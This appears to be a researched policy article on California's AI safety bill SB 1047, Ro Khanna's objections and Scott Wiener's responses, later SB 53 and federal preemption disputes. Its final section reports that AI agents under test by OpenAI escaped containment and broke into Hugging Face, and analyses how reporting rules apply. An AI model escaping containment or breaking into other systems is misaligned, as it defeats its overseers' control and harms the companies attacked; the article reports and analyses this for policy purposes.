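# Ro Khanna's Opposition to California's SB 1047 and Scott Wiener's Response

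## The bill and the dispute in August 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies training the largest and most expensive AI models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener and Newsom are Democrats, and so were some of the bill's most prominent opponents: Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and eight California members of Congress, among them Ro Khanna.

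Khanna, a lawyer who worked in the Commerce Department under President Barack Obama, represents California's 17th Congressional District, which covers part of Silicon Valley. He held the seat in 2024 and won a sixth term in November 2026 by more than 42,000 votes, according to *California's Ro Khanna beats Indian American challenger Ritesh Tandon* (Chowdhury, 2026). He has signalled that he may run for president in 2028.

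Wiener represented San Francisco in the state Senate when he wrote SB 1047. He later wrote SB 53, a narrower AI safety law that Newsom signed in September 2025. In 2026 he won the House seat that Pelosi is giving up. Torrez and Seldon (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* that his opponent, the San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan, conceded. Pelosi had endorsed Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Wiener and Khanna will both serve in California's House delegation from January 2027.

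### What the bill required

As passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) placed duties on the developer of a "covered model", defined as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change the operation counts by regulation. The dollar figures could change only with inflation, so the agency could never have extended the bill to a model that cost $20 million to train from scratch.

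The $10 million threshold also determined who counted as a developer. A start-up that spent less than that adapting someone else's covered model took on none of a developer's duties. The bill is less clear about whether the original developer was responsible for the adapted copy. It made developers responsible for "covered model derivatives" as well as covered models, but its clause on fine-tuned copies, read literally, includes only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A cheaper adaptation would then be neither a covered model nor a derivative, which may not be what the drafters meant.

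The duties aimed at "critical harm", which the bill defined under four heads:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
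- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modification of the model, and when the developer would order a shutdown. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the attorney general on request.

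Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer made that judgement itself, without needing state approval, and answered for it afterwards. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how both compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

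The shutdown duty covered only training runs, models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it was narrower than the phrase "kill switch", often used in the debate, suggests. A company that had published a model's trained parameters (an open-weight model, or "open source" in most writing of the time) did not have to be able to stop copies running on other people's machines.

Starting 1 January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to have an outside auditor check its compliance every year. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would also have protected employees and contractors from retaliation for taking concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, even if the model was too small for the bill's other rules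 to apply or the employer had broken no law.

The attorney general could enforce the bill by suing for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a developer's first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model.

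The bill's last main part was CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power. SB 1047 would have had a 14-member consortium draw up a plan for the cluster by the start of 2026, if the legislature funded the work, but would not have built the cluster itself.

### The text on 13 August and the amendments

Khanna objected on 13 August to the bill "as currently written". Two days later the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it with amendments, which Wiener announced the same day. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists every printed version of the bill, with none between 3 July and 19 August. The text in print when Khanna objected was therefore the 3 July version, which contained none of the five main changes.

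| Provision | Text of 3 July, in print on 13 August | Text that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk of critical harm | Reasonable care to avoid such risk |
| Compliance filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
| State body | New Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | No division; Government Operations Agency and a nine-member board |
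| Civil penalties of 10 and 30 percent | Any violation from 2026 | Only violations that cause death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost | Same count, and cost above $10 million |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Of the changes in the table, only the one to the audit date made the bill stricter. The others match the main amendments announced on 15 August, several of which appear in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

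The July text set a standard of "reasonable assurance", which did not mean full or practical certainty, but the term had little history in the courts. Its replacement, "reasonable care", has centuries of precedent. The think tank Brookings judged in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* that the change probably meant less demanding safety practice and a clearer legal position for developers.

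The amendment dropped the bill's perjury provision, so a false statement to the authorities carried only civil penalties. Some critics had claimed that developers could go to jail for an honest mistake in their safety paperwork, which Brookings counted among the misrepresentations of the bill.

The Frontier Model Division, a new office that could have charged developers fees and issued its own regulations, was cut from the bill. The bill instead gave the rule-making to the Government Operations Agency, whose regulations needed the enlarged board's approval.

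Under the July text, the attorney general could seek the large penalties for any violation, but a court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already done harm or posed an imminent threat. The final text required harm or an imminent threat for the large penalties but not for court orders. The attorney general could still have gone to court over a missing safety protocol before anyone was hurt, but without seeking 10 percent of the training cost.

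Some limits that Wiener's side relied on were already in the published bill when Khanna spoke. The July version had the $100 million threshold, and it limited the shutdown duty for derivatives, which included unmodified copies, to those the developer controlled. The August version applied the same limit to the covered model itself and dropped a requirement that developers and cluster operators publish uniform price schedules.

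### Who wrote what, and when

The exchange between the members of Congress and the bill's supporters took about three weeks:

- **7 August:** Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener with objections to the bill.
- **11 August:** Wiener replied to Lofgren.
- **13 August:** Khanna issued a statement in his own name.
- **15 August:** Eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Lofgren, asked Newsom for a veto.
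- **15 August:** The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11–3, with the amendments.
- **16 August:** Pelosi issued a statement against the bill.
- **The following week:** Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of the bill, answered Pelosi and the eight.
- **28 August:** The Assembly passed the bill 48–16.
- **29 August:** The Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments 30–9.
- **29 September:** Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing mainly that it singled out models by size and ignored how people used them.

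In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that backs the bill and works with its author. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. All three put their names to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

Accounts of the floor votes on SB 1047 differ. Senator Scott Wiener's office put the Assembly vote at 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and the Senate vote at 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The official Assembly count was 48–16, according to the roll call by name in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). For the Senate, the bill history on FastDemocracy gives 30–9 and cites the page of the Senate's journal. Members can sometimes change a vote after the roll, but the Assembly's journal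 for 28 August notes such changes only on other bills. The reason for the difference is unknown. The Senate had first passed the bill by 32–1 on 21 May, so opposition there grew over the summer, although the bill had become milder in most respects.

Khanna took part in the dispute twice, through his own statement of 13 August and as a signer of the delegation letter of 15 August. A later letter from House Science Committee Democrats to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, lists the delegation letter's signers as Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Luis Correa. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, cited the delegation letter when it urged the same outcome after the floor votes. The delegation letter has the same date as the amendments, which did not appear in print until 19 August. Its signers may have known what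 was coming, but the latest text they could read was the one of 3 July.

Pelosi's statement of 16 August contained the best-known line from the congressional opposition, that SB 1047 was "well-intentioned but ill informed". Khanna's wording was milder. In the passage that SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted, he agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation and said he could "appreciate the intention behind SB 1047". But he thought the bill would not work, would punish entrepreneurs and small businesses, and would hurt innovation in California. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied to Pelosi and all eight signers together and treated her statement as largely a repetition of their letter, which makes it easy to misattribute her words to Khanna.

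## Khanna's three charges against the bill and the replies

Khanna named no provision of SB 1047 in his short statement. The San José website Opportunity Now, which published *Silicon Valley Reps*, reprinted it as two paragraphs. In the first, Khanna wrote that he had been pushing for AI regulation that would protect workers and address misinformation, deepfakes and a widening wealth gap. He agreed that legislation was needed. His whole case against the bill was that he was "concerned" it would be "ineffective", would be "punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses", and would hurt California's "spirit of innovation". In the second paragraph, he described what he wanted instead.

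That is probably the full text. Opportunity Now marked no cuts, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) gives the press release's title in a footnote as "Khanna Statement on SB 1047 and the Path Forward on Artificial Intelligence". One paragraph on the bill and one on the path forward would fit that title. The San Francisco Chronicle story in Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* also reports only three concerns from Khanna: the bill's efficacy, the punishment of developers and stifled innovation.

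The reasons for Khanna's charges have to come from other documents. Some are in the delegation letter, which he signed two days later. Others appear only in letters by Zoe Lofgren that he did not sign. Those are the nearest available arguments for his conclusions, but they may not have been his own.

Wiener is not known to have replied to Khanna by name. He sent his fullest answer to a congressional critic, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), to Lofgren on 11 August, two days before Khanna's statement. A Chronicle story on 15 August mentioned Khanna's concerns but quoted Wiener only on the amended bill and on Congress's failure to regulate technology. The one direct reply came from Gandhi, whose open letter does not mention Khanna's own statement.

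### Whether the bill would have been ineffective

Khanna may have meant that the bill would do nothing about misinformation, deepfakes and inequality, which he had just listed. Gandhi conceded that it would do nothing about deepfakes and misinformation. Whether this counts against the bill depends on the separate question of which risks a legislature should address first.

He may also have meant that the bill would fail in its aim of preventing critical harm. That could happen if the tests it relied on missed dangerous models, or if such models reached people by a route the bill did not cover.

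Lofgren made the argument about tests in her letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardised evaluations that could confirm with confidence whether a system could cause a critical harm. She also objected that the bill made firms follow guidance that industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet produced. The delegation letter, which Khanna had signed by 15 August, repeated the point about immature methods.

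Wiener had already answered that in July NIST had issued a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, and that the largest developers had promised, first to the White House and then in Seoul, to do this kind of testing. He argued that because the bill referred to outside standards, its requirements could improve with them, and that waiting until the standards were completely clear would mean never legislating. Gandhi added that the bill did not make NIST's guidance binding. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as the California Legislature passed it, supports this, since it required developers to "consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance.

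So the bill did not require anyone to follow guidance that had not been written. Lofgren was right that the guidance was unfinished, as Wiener acknowledged, and the bill's supporters made some concessions on testing. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that developers would no longer have to specify their tests before training began, because testing can be iterative and it might not be possible to name the tests in advance.

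These replies show that developers could have complied, but not that compliance would have prevented much harm. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Wiener told Pelosi in his reply that "each and every one" of the large labs had promised to perform the tests. Those promises are good evidence that testing was affordable but weak evidence that it worked. A company could run every test it had promised, miss a dangerous capability because the tests were poor, and still have taken reasonable care, particularly if its competitors were using the same tests.

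In a letter of 1 July to the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Wiener had already addressed what a law would add to the promises. Voluntary commitments may shift as companies change leadership and come under competitive pressure, he wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). If a developer's tests were poor, the records required by the bill would at least have provided evidence of how poor they were.

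In a letter of 19 August, after the bill was amended, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo argued that if California restricted the release of a dangerous modified model, somebody in another state could publish it and Californians could download it. House Science Committee Democrats published the letter, which Khanna did not sign. Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, and said the delegation letter had proposed the same.

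Wiener generally maintained that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. That would normally include the company that trained the original model, but not a person who spent a few thousand dollars removing the model's safeguards and uploading the result, whether in California or elsewhere. To guard against that person, the bill relied on the original developer to work out beforehand what a modified copy could do, which again depended on the quality of the tests.

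### Whether it would have punished small businesses

Taken literally, this charge means that the bill would impose duties or penalties on small firms. Wiener had been denying this since before the bill included the $100 million threshold. "We're not looking to cover startups," he told a town hall, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Brookings also read the bill as exempting small start-ups, small businesses and academics.

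This can be checked with three imaginary firms. Firm A trains its own model from scratch with $5 million of computing power. Firms B and C each download an open-weight covered model and fine-tune it, Firm B with $2 million of computing power and Firm C with $12 million. For Firms B and C, only the number of operations mattered under the July text, as the law firm Orrick (2024) described it that month. Under the final text, the cost mattered too.

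| Firm | Text in print on 13 August | Text that passed |
|---|---|---|
| A: trains a model for $5 million | No developer's duties | No developer's duties |
| B: fine-tunes a covered model for $2 million | Duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations | No developer's duties, at any operation count |
| C: fine-tunes a covered model for $12 million | Duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations |

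For training from scratch, the bill paired 10^26 operations with $100 million. If that were the going rate, $1 million would buy 10^24 operations, so Firm B would get 2 × 10^24 and Firm C 1.2 × 10^25. Both are below the bill's count of 3 × 10^25, which would cost about $30 million, so neither firm would have had a developer's duties under either text. Computing prices would have had to fall by 60 percent to bring in Firm C, and by more than 90 percent to bring in Firm B under the July text.

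The July text, however, had no dollar threshold to keep Firm B out of the bill if the operation count for fine-tuning were lowered. The planned Frontier Model Division could have changed that count from 2027, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis from June. The amendment added a dollar threshold that Calvin called permanent, so a lower count could then have brought in Firm C but not Firm B. Khanna's worry therefore never had a basis for a company like Firm A. For companies that fine-tune large models, it had some basis on the day he published it and much less two days later.

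Small firms did have one direct obligation, because the whistleblower rules also applied to contractors working for a covered developer. The commentator Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* called these protections a "tiny exception" to the rule that the bill left small firms alone. Before the amendments, contractors would also have needed their own internal whistleblowing programmes, but Calvin noted that the amended bill let them use the developer's.

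On the charge about "individual entrepreneurs", the perjury clause came closest to punishing a person, and the amendments removed it. An entrepreneur with a small model would not have had to sign a certificate anyway.

In his letter of 1 July to Y Combinator and a16z, Wiener wrote that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, whatever the developer's size, under ordinary negligence law, while only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. He overstated his case when he added that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, since the version of the bill printed two days later allowed civil penalties for any violation.

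### Open-weight models and the indirect cost

The bill could also hurt small firms that have no duties under it. In her letter of 7 August, Lofgren pointed out that smaller companies have advanced models to work with because bigger companies publish them. She argued that developers would stop publishing their models if the law held them liable for what others did with those models. She cited a federal report from July that had advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also warned that the bill would deter small businesses from building on open-source models. Khanna's statement does not mention open-source models, but this argument supports his conclusion better than the one his wording suggests.

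On 1 July Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had been trained on 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have covered any of the models that start-ups were using at the time. Developers could also have kept publishing any model that cost less than $100 million to train. However, start-ups stood to lose access to later and larger models.

For those models, the text available to Khanna gave a publisher good reason to hesitate. According to the law firm Foley (2024), a copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a derivative of the original, and developers could not release a model if its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The publisher would therefore have been responsible for Firm B's $2 million copy. Wiener had told the town hall that developers would not be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model, but at the rate used above, the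 fine-tuning would have needed about $30 million of computing power to count as significant.

The amendments reduced developers' exposure to liability. They set a milder standard of care and excluded harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. As an example, Calvin said the original developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

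Gandhi told the members of Congress that once another company had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, responsibility for safety passed to that company. Under the final text, responsibility passed only if the fine-tuning also reached the required number of operations. Firm C's copy, fine-tuned for $12 million using 1.2 × 10^25 operations, would therefore have remained a derivative of the original model.

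The bill also required a publisher to plan for cheap modifications. Its safety protocol had to cover later changes to the model, which the California Legislature defined to include the removal of safeguards. If somebody stripped the safeguards from a published model for very little money and the model then gave real help in making a weapon, the publisher would probably have had to show that it had taken reasonable care before release.

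The amended bill therefore still gave companies some incentive to withhold models. That was its purpose for models that could help with mass killing, but it would hurt start-ups if companies also withheld harmless models because they could not be sure they were harmless. How often that would happen depends on how reliable the tests are, so Lofgren's complaint about immature science is a stronger objection here than as an argument about the bill's effectiveness.

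She had also warned that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system that its developer could switch off at any time. Wiener replied that the shutdown duty did not cover published copies. A start-up renting access to a model on the developer's servers could still have been cut off, but it already depends on the developer to keep those servers running.

By 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo were raising nearly the opposite objection to Khanna's. In the letter from House Science Committee Democrats, they argued that if only a few major firms had to comply, as the bill's supporters said, those firms could influence the regulators and protect their position. They wanted ways for small firms to comply safely with the same requirements as large ones.

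### Whether it would have hurt innovation in California

The delegation letter made a more testable claim than the one about a "spirit of innovation". Its signers saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Lofgren had used the same sentence on 7 August and supported it with an example. Meta, which publishes the Llama models, had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal systems (ones that handle images and other media as well as text) in Europe. She attributed this to Europe's "precautionary rules" but didn't say which ones.

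Wiener's main reply deals only with companies moving away, not with companies withholding a model. He told Lofgren that the bill's duties depended on doing business in California, so a company that trained its models in Texas and sold them in Los Angeles would have had the same duties as one in San Francisco. The final text's definition of a developer doesn't mention location, so reincorporating in another state would not have reduced a company's duties under the bill.

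Meta avoided European rules by keeping a product out of the European market, not by moving. Under Wiener's reading of the bill, a reluctant company could do the same in California. Wiener answered that few companies would give up the world's fifth-largest economy. Gandhi agreed and cited the low estimated cost of compliance, but did not give the estimate. The European Union's economy is several times the size of California's, and Meta still held back a product there. But Meta did not leave Europe, and one company's decision about one line of products is weak evidence of what the whole industry would do under a different law.

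For open-weight models, the warning is also hard to reconcile with what Lofgren and Eshoo wrote on 19 August, that Californians could download any model published in another state. If they could, a developer would struggle to withhold a published model from California alone.

Wiener also told Lofgren that critics had made similar predictions whenever California regulated to protect the public, including when it passed its data privacy law, and that these predictions had "consistently proven false". In his letter to Y Combinator and a16z, he recalled that some in the technology industry had declared San Francisco finished and named Miami and Austin as the new centres, before San Francisco came "roaring back". Later in August he called the idea of companies fleeing a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported.

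The privacy law is a fair comparison in one respect, because by Wiener's account it also applies to companies doing business in California, wherever they are based. It shows that the state could regulate its largest industry without driving it out, but not how much the law slowed product development, and Wiener offered no figures on that. SB 1047 also could have barred a company from releasing a product because of what other people might do with it, which a privacy law doesn't do.

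Gandhi cited an outside expert, AnnaLee Saxenian, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies regional economies, particularly Silicon Valley's. She had said of SB 1047 that "the Silicon Valley ecosystem isn't going away because of reasonable regulation", and that balanced rules would strengthen the region's advantage. Given her record, her view deserves more weight than either side's forecasts about where companies would go. But she was speaking of regulation with "a small burden of compliance", and Khanna and Wiener disagreed about how large the bill's burden would be.

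## Which AI risks to regulate first, and whether a state should do it

In his statement, Khanna described what he wanted instead of SB 1047. He said lawmakers should start with "the most immediate issue at hand", which he took to be the clear labelling and marketing of AI-generated products. Next, he wanted stronger privacy rules to make misinformation harder to spread and target. Finally, in the version that Opportunity Now reprinted, he wanted antitrust law so that people would not depend on "just one or two platforms for information".

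All three proposals concern what people read and see online. They would do little for the workers Khanna had mentioned a paragraph earlier and nothing to prevent critical harm, since a label on a chatbot does not stop it from helping someone attack a power grid. Khanna was arguing for dealing with a different problem first, and he offered no solution to the one SB 1047 addressed.

### Present harms and catastrophic ones

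The delegation letter criticised the bill's aim more directly. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), the letter called the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and complained that the bill largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. Much of this wording came from Lofgren's letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats. Her letter also listed discrimination, environmental damage and lost jobs, and said there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons resulting from advanced models.

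This complaint can mean that present harms matter more than catastrophic ones, that legislators should regulate present harms first, or that a bill on catastrophes makes present harms harder to regulate. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Wiener disputed that the harms targeted by the bill were "hypothetical". In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he told Lofgren that the bill was about tangible threats, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST had all named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an area of concern. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Gandhi also pointed to a study in which researchers turned GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's main models, into a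 system with rudimentary web-hacking skills.

This was evidence that models were becoming more capable, but not that they had caused mass casualties, so Lofgren's factual point stood. Still, the lack of past casualties is a weak argument against a law meant to prevent the first ones. It better supports limiting the law's burdens until the evidence improves, so the dispute again depends on how burdensome the bill would have been.

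In his own statement, Khanna says only that labelling should come first. The order matters if limits such as committee time or political support force legislators to choose. Wiener replied that they did not have to choose. He wrote that Congress often combines many proposals on a subject into one package, whereas California's legislature considers bills one by one and rarely expects any of them to solve a whole problem. The session had begun with more than 50 bills on AI, and about 30 were still pending on 11 August. Gandhi called the choice between near and distant risks a "false dichotomy" and asked for a "both/and" approach.

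### What became of Khanna's three priorities in California

If SB 1047 had hindered bills on present harms, the record of the 2024 session should show signs of it. Wiener gave Lofgren a list of nine such bills. Five dealt with deepfakes and other synthetic images, one with automated decisions, and three mainly with disclosure or labelling. He wrote before Khanna's statement appeared, so he did not choose the bills to match Khanna's priorities.

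| Khanna's priority | Bills on Wiener's list | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | SB 942: tools for detecting AI-generated content | Became law |
| Labelling | AB 2355: disclosure in political advertisements made with AI | Became law |
| Labelling | AB 3211: disclosure and records of where content came from | Stopped in the Senate |
| Privacy | None | – |
| Antitrust | None | – |

SB 942, a labelling law, comes closest to Khanna's first priority. It became law on 19 September 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024), ten days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It took effect in August 2026, according to the title of the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. The legislature passed both bills in the same session. AB 3211, which CCIA considered too broad and complex to implement on a large scale, did not pass.

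The legislature did consider a privacy bill that was not on Wiener's list, AB 2877, which would have barred developers from training AI on a consumer's personal information without permission. A committee stopped it on 15 August, LexBlog reported. SB 1047 cleared its own committee the same day, but that does not show that one bill displaced the other. AB 2930, on automated decisions, also failed in the Senate that month, according to the law firm Covington & Burling. Wiener had offered another explanation for such defeats when he told Lofgren that some of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting some or all of the bills on his list.

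Newsom signed three of the deepfake bills on Wiener's list: AB 1836, AB 2655 and AB 2839. Jasnow's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* counts 18 AI bills signed that September, while a lawyer quoted by Roll Call counted 17 and said the veto had "received all the attention". SB 1047 may well have drawn public attention away from those bills, but there is little sign that it kept them from passing. The list was a good answer to Lofgren, who had complained about deepfakes and discrimination, but a weaker one to Khanna because it contained nothing on two of his three priorities.

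### Whether to leave it to Congress

Khanna's statement did not argue that California was the wrong place to regulate AI. The delegation letter he signed made part of that argument by calling for federal controls on weapon-making tools. Lofgren and Eshoo made it in full in their letter of 19 August.

They wrote that they had often defended California's laws against federal preemption, including its privacy law and its special standing under the Clean Air Act. But they thought a state should defer when the federal interest was substantial, as they believed it was with SB 1047. They argued that AI had an international reach, that only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries, and that the American lead over China was not guaranteed. In the letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published, they also cited the committee's experience, including fifteen hearings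 since 2019 in which the risks of AI were a major focus. Fortune reported a more practical objection from OpenAI, that separate state laws would produce a confusing patchwork.

Wiener argued that California should act because Congress would not, which did not require him to claim that states were better suited to regulate AI. On 15 August he said that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks", according to Government Technology. He had told Lofgren that Congress still had no law on data privacy or net neutrality, and that California had stepped in on both.

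Gandhi replied that if members of Congress disliked a state's law, they could pass a federal one that overrode it. Congress does have that power, but if Wiener was right that it was too divided to regulate AI, it would probably also be too divided to override California. A badly designed state law could then stay in force for years. If California deferred to Congress instead, the same gridlock would leave it waiting for a law that might never come.

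On the day of the veto, Lofgren said that AI risk was a federal issue and that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation then asked the California members of Congress who had sought the veto to lead on a national law, starting with the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

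Two years later, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Congress had "done little to rein in the AI industry". In November 2026, one bipartisan attempt at an AI safety law was still an outline, which its backers presented in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Wiener's forecast about Congress was right, which weakens the argument that California should have waited, though it does not make SB 1047 a good bill.

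### SB 53 and Khanna's defence of state laws

California again acted before Congress when Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. In a press release, Wiener's office described it as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. SB 53 left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and yearly outside audits, Mission Local reported.

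That same month, Khanna said at a conference in Washington that "we need basic safety regulations," according to Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI*. He saw the country's lack of any AI regulation as the problem.

Republicans in Congress and the White House were trying to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate had rejected one such moratorium by 99 to 1. When its supporters tried to revive it in a defence bill, Khanna joined dozens of other House Democrats in a letter of protest dated 26 November, published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025). Pelosi and Ami Bera, who had both opposed SB 1047, signed it too. The signers called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said it would be irresponsible to bar them from acting while federal protections were missing. They praised SB 53 as a "common-sense framework" that protected the public without slowing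 innovation or overburdening smaller developers.

Khanna made the same case in an interview on 1 December. He argued that a meaningful federal law was unlikely, so blocking the states would remove the only remaining way to regulate AI, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Congressman Ro Khanna on AI job displacement, Epstein transparency* (2025). He used the debate over SB 1047 as a case study. Ten days later, President Trump issued an executive order threatening to sue states that regulated AI and withhold federal money from them. Rep. Zoe Lofgren called the order unlawful in her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025), but she still wanted Congress to pass a single federal standard.

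By the following spring, Khanna wanted much more than labels. *AI for the People* (Khanna, 2026), an essay for The Nation, proposed seven principles for AI, most of them about jobs, taxes, data centres and online speech. In the seventh, he called for "mandatory third-party verification of advanced AI models" to prevent serious harm to society. He considered the voluntary work of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation insufficient and asked for an agency to regulate AI "like we do with nuclear energy or aviation". He also expected state attorneys general to defend their states' laws against Trump's order and win some of the cases.

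Some of what Khanna wanted resembles the bill he had opposed. SB 1047's outside auditors would have checked a developer's compliance, whereas Khanna wanted someone to verify the models themselves. The agency he wanted could well have been stricter than anything in SB 1047. Nuclear and aviation regulators approve reactors and aircraft before anyone may operate them. In 2024, Wiener had told Lofgren that requiring government clearance before a model's release would be "overly invasive".

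### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Office of Emergency Services official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local explained that the law requires reports of a limited set of incidents outside an evaluation, such as injuries, deaths or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model.

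In September Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Whether he is right depends on what "covered" means.

The break-in was probably not a critical harm, since nobody is known to have died and no public account puts the damage near the bill's $500 million threshold. But SB 1047, as passed, would have required developers to report safety incidents even if no critical harm had happened. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, including a covered model acting on its own in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. Agents that escape a test and attack another company seem to fit both descriptions, and the definition made no exception for tests.

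Two conditions remain. The models had to be covered models, which Wiener did not show, and the break-in had to have demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at one company was far from causing mass casualties. The state could have answered that the bill's clause on autonomous models addressed agents able to break out and attack in large numbers, which seems the stronger reading. On that reading, if the models were large enough, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it.

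It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Its ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk exempted models used only for training or reasonable evaluation. The yearly audits and the duties that began before training would still have applied.

Those audits might have mattered more afterwards, because an auditor under SB 1047 would have had to examine whether OpenAI was following its own safety protocol. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to judge how well the company's safeguards had worked.

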